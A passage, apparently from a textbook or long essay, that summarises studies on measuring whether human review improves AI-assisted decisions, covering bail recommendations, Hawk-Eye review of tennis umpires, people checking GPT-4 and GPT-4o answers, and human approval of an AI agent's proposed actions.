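*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, but the judge made the final decision in every case.

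The researchers count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or requires bail from someone who would have behaved if released. The court records show only the first kind of error, because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have acted after a simple release.

Random assignment makes it possible to measure the *change* in the second kind of error. The two halves contain, apart from chance, the same share of people who would behave if released. Each of those people is either released (R) or required to post bail unnecessarily (U). Writing 1 for the half with recommendations and 0 for the half without,

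U₁ + R₁ = U₀ + R₀, so U₁ − U₀ = R₀ − R₁

Everything on the right of the second equation is in the records. In an invented example with 1,000 cases in each half:

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released and misbehaved | 140 | 130 |
| Released and behaved | 560 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

The recommendation reduced wrongful releases by 10. It also reduced unnecessary bail by 30, because 30 more people who behave well went free. Total errors therefore fell by 40. The number of unnecessary bail decisions in the first column is unknown and could be between 30 and 300. The trial can measure the effect of the recommendation without measuring how good the judge is.

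This reasoning assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant about a bad score and the defendant then behaved differently, the two halves would no longer be comparable. The reasoning also assumes that the judge's decisions don't depend on recommendations in earlier cases, though they might, because the same judge decided cases in both halves. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce that risk.

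The interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled. The judge disagreed with the formula's recommendation in 30% of cases when it was not shown and 25% when it was, so seeing the recommendation changed some decisions. But it did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three outcomes: failing to appear in court, a new crime, or a new violent crime. These results are provisional and cover one county and one formula, and a small benefit or harm is still possible.

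The data also help show whether a judge improves on simply following the formula. The trial gives only a range for the difference in error rates, because no defendant's release depended on the formula alone. The outcome of release is known when the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended bail, but not when the judge required bail and the formula recommended release. The second kind of disagreement occurred in only 7% to 9% of cases. Each of these cases could count for or against the formula, so the range is at most about 15 percentage points wide.

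Even with that uncertainty, the formula alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Whether the judge is better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge did better than the formula if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For failure to appear, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which did better.

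The same method can evaluate a system that was not part of the trial, as long as someone can run the system on the case records afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, an open language model, and found that it too would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Newer models might do better.

The scoring counts bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have misbehaved after release. Some of those people pay the bail and misbehave anyway, so a "correct" decision doesn't always prevent harm.

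### Umpires who know a machine may overrule them

In professional tennis, cameras record where the ball landed whatever the umpire calls, which avoids the problem of selective labels. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have it overruled by Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm. Hawk-Eye was already recording landing positions at some tournaments before then, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) could compare umpires' first calls with and without the prospect of review, using 109 men's matches from before challenges were introduced and 589 from afterwards.

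For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the umpires' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a fall of about 8%. With a standard error of 0.8 points, this could be chance. Distance from the line is a good measure of difficulty, and dividing the balls by distance gives a different picture:

| Balls | Error rate without review | Change under review, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
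| Serves, 20 to 100 mm from the line | 9.1% | −1.7 (0.9) |
| Serves, within 20 mm | 31.9% | +7.3 (2.1) |
| Other shots, 20 to 100 mm | 8.0% | −2.0 (0.9) |
| Other shots, within 20 mm | 32.5% | −3.1 (3.2) |

On the closest serves, errors rose by 22.9%. The easier band has about four times as many serves, so the small improvement there cancels out this large increase, and the average change for all serves is almost exactly zero. An evaluator who looked only at that average would conclude that review made no difference to how umpires call serves.

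The type of error also changed. Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed up to 20 mm in. Umpires had started calling more close balls in, 49% instead of 43%.

Almog and colleagues suggest that this is because the two errors have different consequences. If Hawk-Eye overrules an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and the winner is clear. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, often in front of an annoyed player. After Hawk-Eye overruled a call, umpires also tended to avoid repeating that type of error on later close balls in the same match, and this adjustment seemed larger after a wrong "out" call.

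That explanation is plausible, but tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and the data don't identify individual umpires. The main measure of the shift, which compares the change in errors just outside the line with the change just inside it, is 14.5 points. It fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only tournaments with data from both periods. The direction of the shift is therefore better established than its size.

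None of this means that review made tennis worse, because players challenged some of the wrong calls and Hawk-Eye corrected them. The following figures are for every 100 balls within 100 mm of a line, without statistical adjustment:

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Umpires' calls without review | 13.9 |
| Umpires' first calls under review | 12.5 |
| Final calls under review | 9.0 |

The right value of E is 13.9, which gives 4.9 errors prevented. An evaluator with data only from after 2006 might use 12.5 and credit review with about 3.4, the number of calls Hawk-Eye corrected. That leaves out the errors umpires stopped making because they knew a player might challenge them. A silent run also misses any effect that the prospect of review has on the first decision, for example if staff become careless because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

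Counting all errors equally may also be wrong. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in umpires' behaviour would reduce the value of review, instead of increasing it, if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much damage as a wrong "out" call.

In the escalation example, the reviewers' average effect could also hide harm on the hardest cases. Suppose they prevent 15 errors on 80 of the escalated cases but add 3 on the hardest 20, for a net reduction of 12. The organisation would do better to send those 20 to a specialist, or even back to the model. It should choose the difficulty bands before looking at the results, because with many small groups, the reviewers will appear harmful in a few by chance.

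### Three baselines for people who check AI answers

When a person checks an AI's answers, the result can be compared with at least three baselines: the person working alone, the AI working alone, and a person who accepts every AI answer. The last two produce the same errors, but the third also takes up a person's time. Checking improves accuracy only if it leads to fewer errors than accepting every answer.

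A person can also beat both the person-alone and AI-alone baselines without checking anything. Suppose someone faces 100 questions, knows the answers to 30, and guesses the other 70 with a one-in-seven chance of being right. Alone, they make 60 errors. The AI alone makes 25, spread evenly over the questions the person knows and doesn't know. The person makes 20 when working with the AI.

| Baseline | Expected errors (E) | Prevented, if the person with AI makes 20 |
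|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 40 |
| AI alone, or accepting every answer | 25 | 5 |
| Using own answer when known, otherwise accepting the AI's | 17.5 | −2.5 |

The person looks like a useful supervisor against the first two baselines. But the third baseline requires no ability to spot a bad answer, and it produces fewer errors. It would also stop being useful as supervision on questions too hard for the person, where they would accept every answer.

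Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this strategy explains part of a well-known result from 2022, in which people talking to a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. They reanalysed the transcripts from a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. If cross-examining the model explained the improvement, longer conversations should have gone better. However, harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors, so the message counts are weak evidence unless the analysis adjusts for difficulty. In a second test, on long stories that people had no time to read in full, conversation length made no clear difference.

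### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right, but people using it got 69%, significantly less. Others who also saw the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

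The main experiment gave people more time and a better way to check. For each of 48 questions, 106 British freelancers went through these steps:

1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Half of them also saw six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI, then gave final probabilities.

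GPT-4 was right on 75% of the 48 questions, so accepting every answer would have produced 12 errors. After up to 16 hours of research each, participants without the research questions were right 74% of the time, or about 12.5 errors each, and those with them were right 73% of the time, or about 13 errors each. The difference between the groups was not significant, and on average neither group made fewer errors than accepting every answer would have. Everyone faced the same questions, so the comparison with accepting GPT-4's answers needs no adjustment for difficulty.

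Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took that as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The research questions GPT-4 suggested may not have helped much. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

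The experiment had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Such a group would show how much of the misplaced confidence came from the answer and how much from misleading or difficult sources. It would also supply a baseline for people working alone, which the participants' first probabilities can't provide because they were given before any research.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply to two simple methods, tested on two-choice questions with non-experts working in specialist fields. They did not test stronger methods, such as a multi-round debate between two AI models. The results also come from models released in 2023. A newer model would make fewer errors on the same questions, so a supervisor would have fewer to prevent, and people might trust it even more readily.

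### Escalation tested on real statements

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the kind of escalation described at the start of this section, using true-or-false statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, whether or not a participant would see it. This amounts to a silent run over the whole set, and the researchers already knew which statements were true.

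In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's probability for each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had always followed GPT-4o. This small difference again combines opposite effects. When GPT-4o's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for following the model. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had accepted the model's answer.

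The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on new participants:

| Who decides | Error rate |
|---|---|
| People, without GPT-4o's probability | 31.1% |
| People, with GPT-4o's probability | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o alone | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 25.1% |

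People with GPT-4o's help made fewer errors than people alone but more than GPT-4o alone, so whether combining the two appears to help depends on the baseline. Escalation, in which people judged only the statements GPT-4o was uncertain about and did not see its probability, led to fewer errors than either baseline. People got roughly 36% of the escalated statements wrong, which is higher than GPT-4o's 26.7% error rate on all statements but lower than its error rate would have been on the escalated ones.

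Agarwal and colleagues had used the first-stage results to predict the four error rates in the table that involve people, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that first-stage data can supply a baseline for a new division of work, at least when the task and the kind of participant stay the same.

These participants trusted the AI too little when it was confident, whereas the freelancers became too sure of GPT-4's wrong answers. The difference may come from the task. Most people can look up a fact about a football club and may overrate what they find, but few can judge a question about surgery, so they have little to check the AI's answer against. In both experiments, people who checked everything did about as well as the AI alone, so an evaluator who compared them only with unaided people would have missed the problem.

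The cut-offs of 33% and 69% apply only to this version of GPT-4o and these participants. A better model would be confident about more statements, and professional fact-checkers might improve on its judgements even when it is confident. An organisation that changes its model should therefore repeat the silent run before deciding which cases to escalate.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

The same methods can evaluate people who approve the actions of an *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks such as sending emails or changing files. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a supervisor blocks 30, including 6 of the harmful ones. If the baseline is approving everything, E is 10 and O is 4, so the supervisor prevented 6 harmful actions but also blocked 24 harmless ones. The approval rate doesn't distinguish between the two, since it would be 97% even if all 30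 blocked actions had been harmless.

Blocked actions have the selective labels problem, since nobody sees what they would have done. A company can sometimes run them in an isolated copy of its systems and look at the result. This works well for a command that deletes files, but less well for an email whose effect depends on the reply. To compare two supervisors, the company could show both the same recorded actions. Otherwise, a supervisor whose agent makes obvious mistakes will seem more vigilant than one whose agent makes subtle ones.
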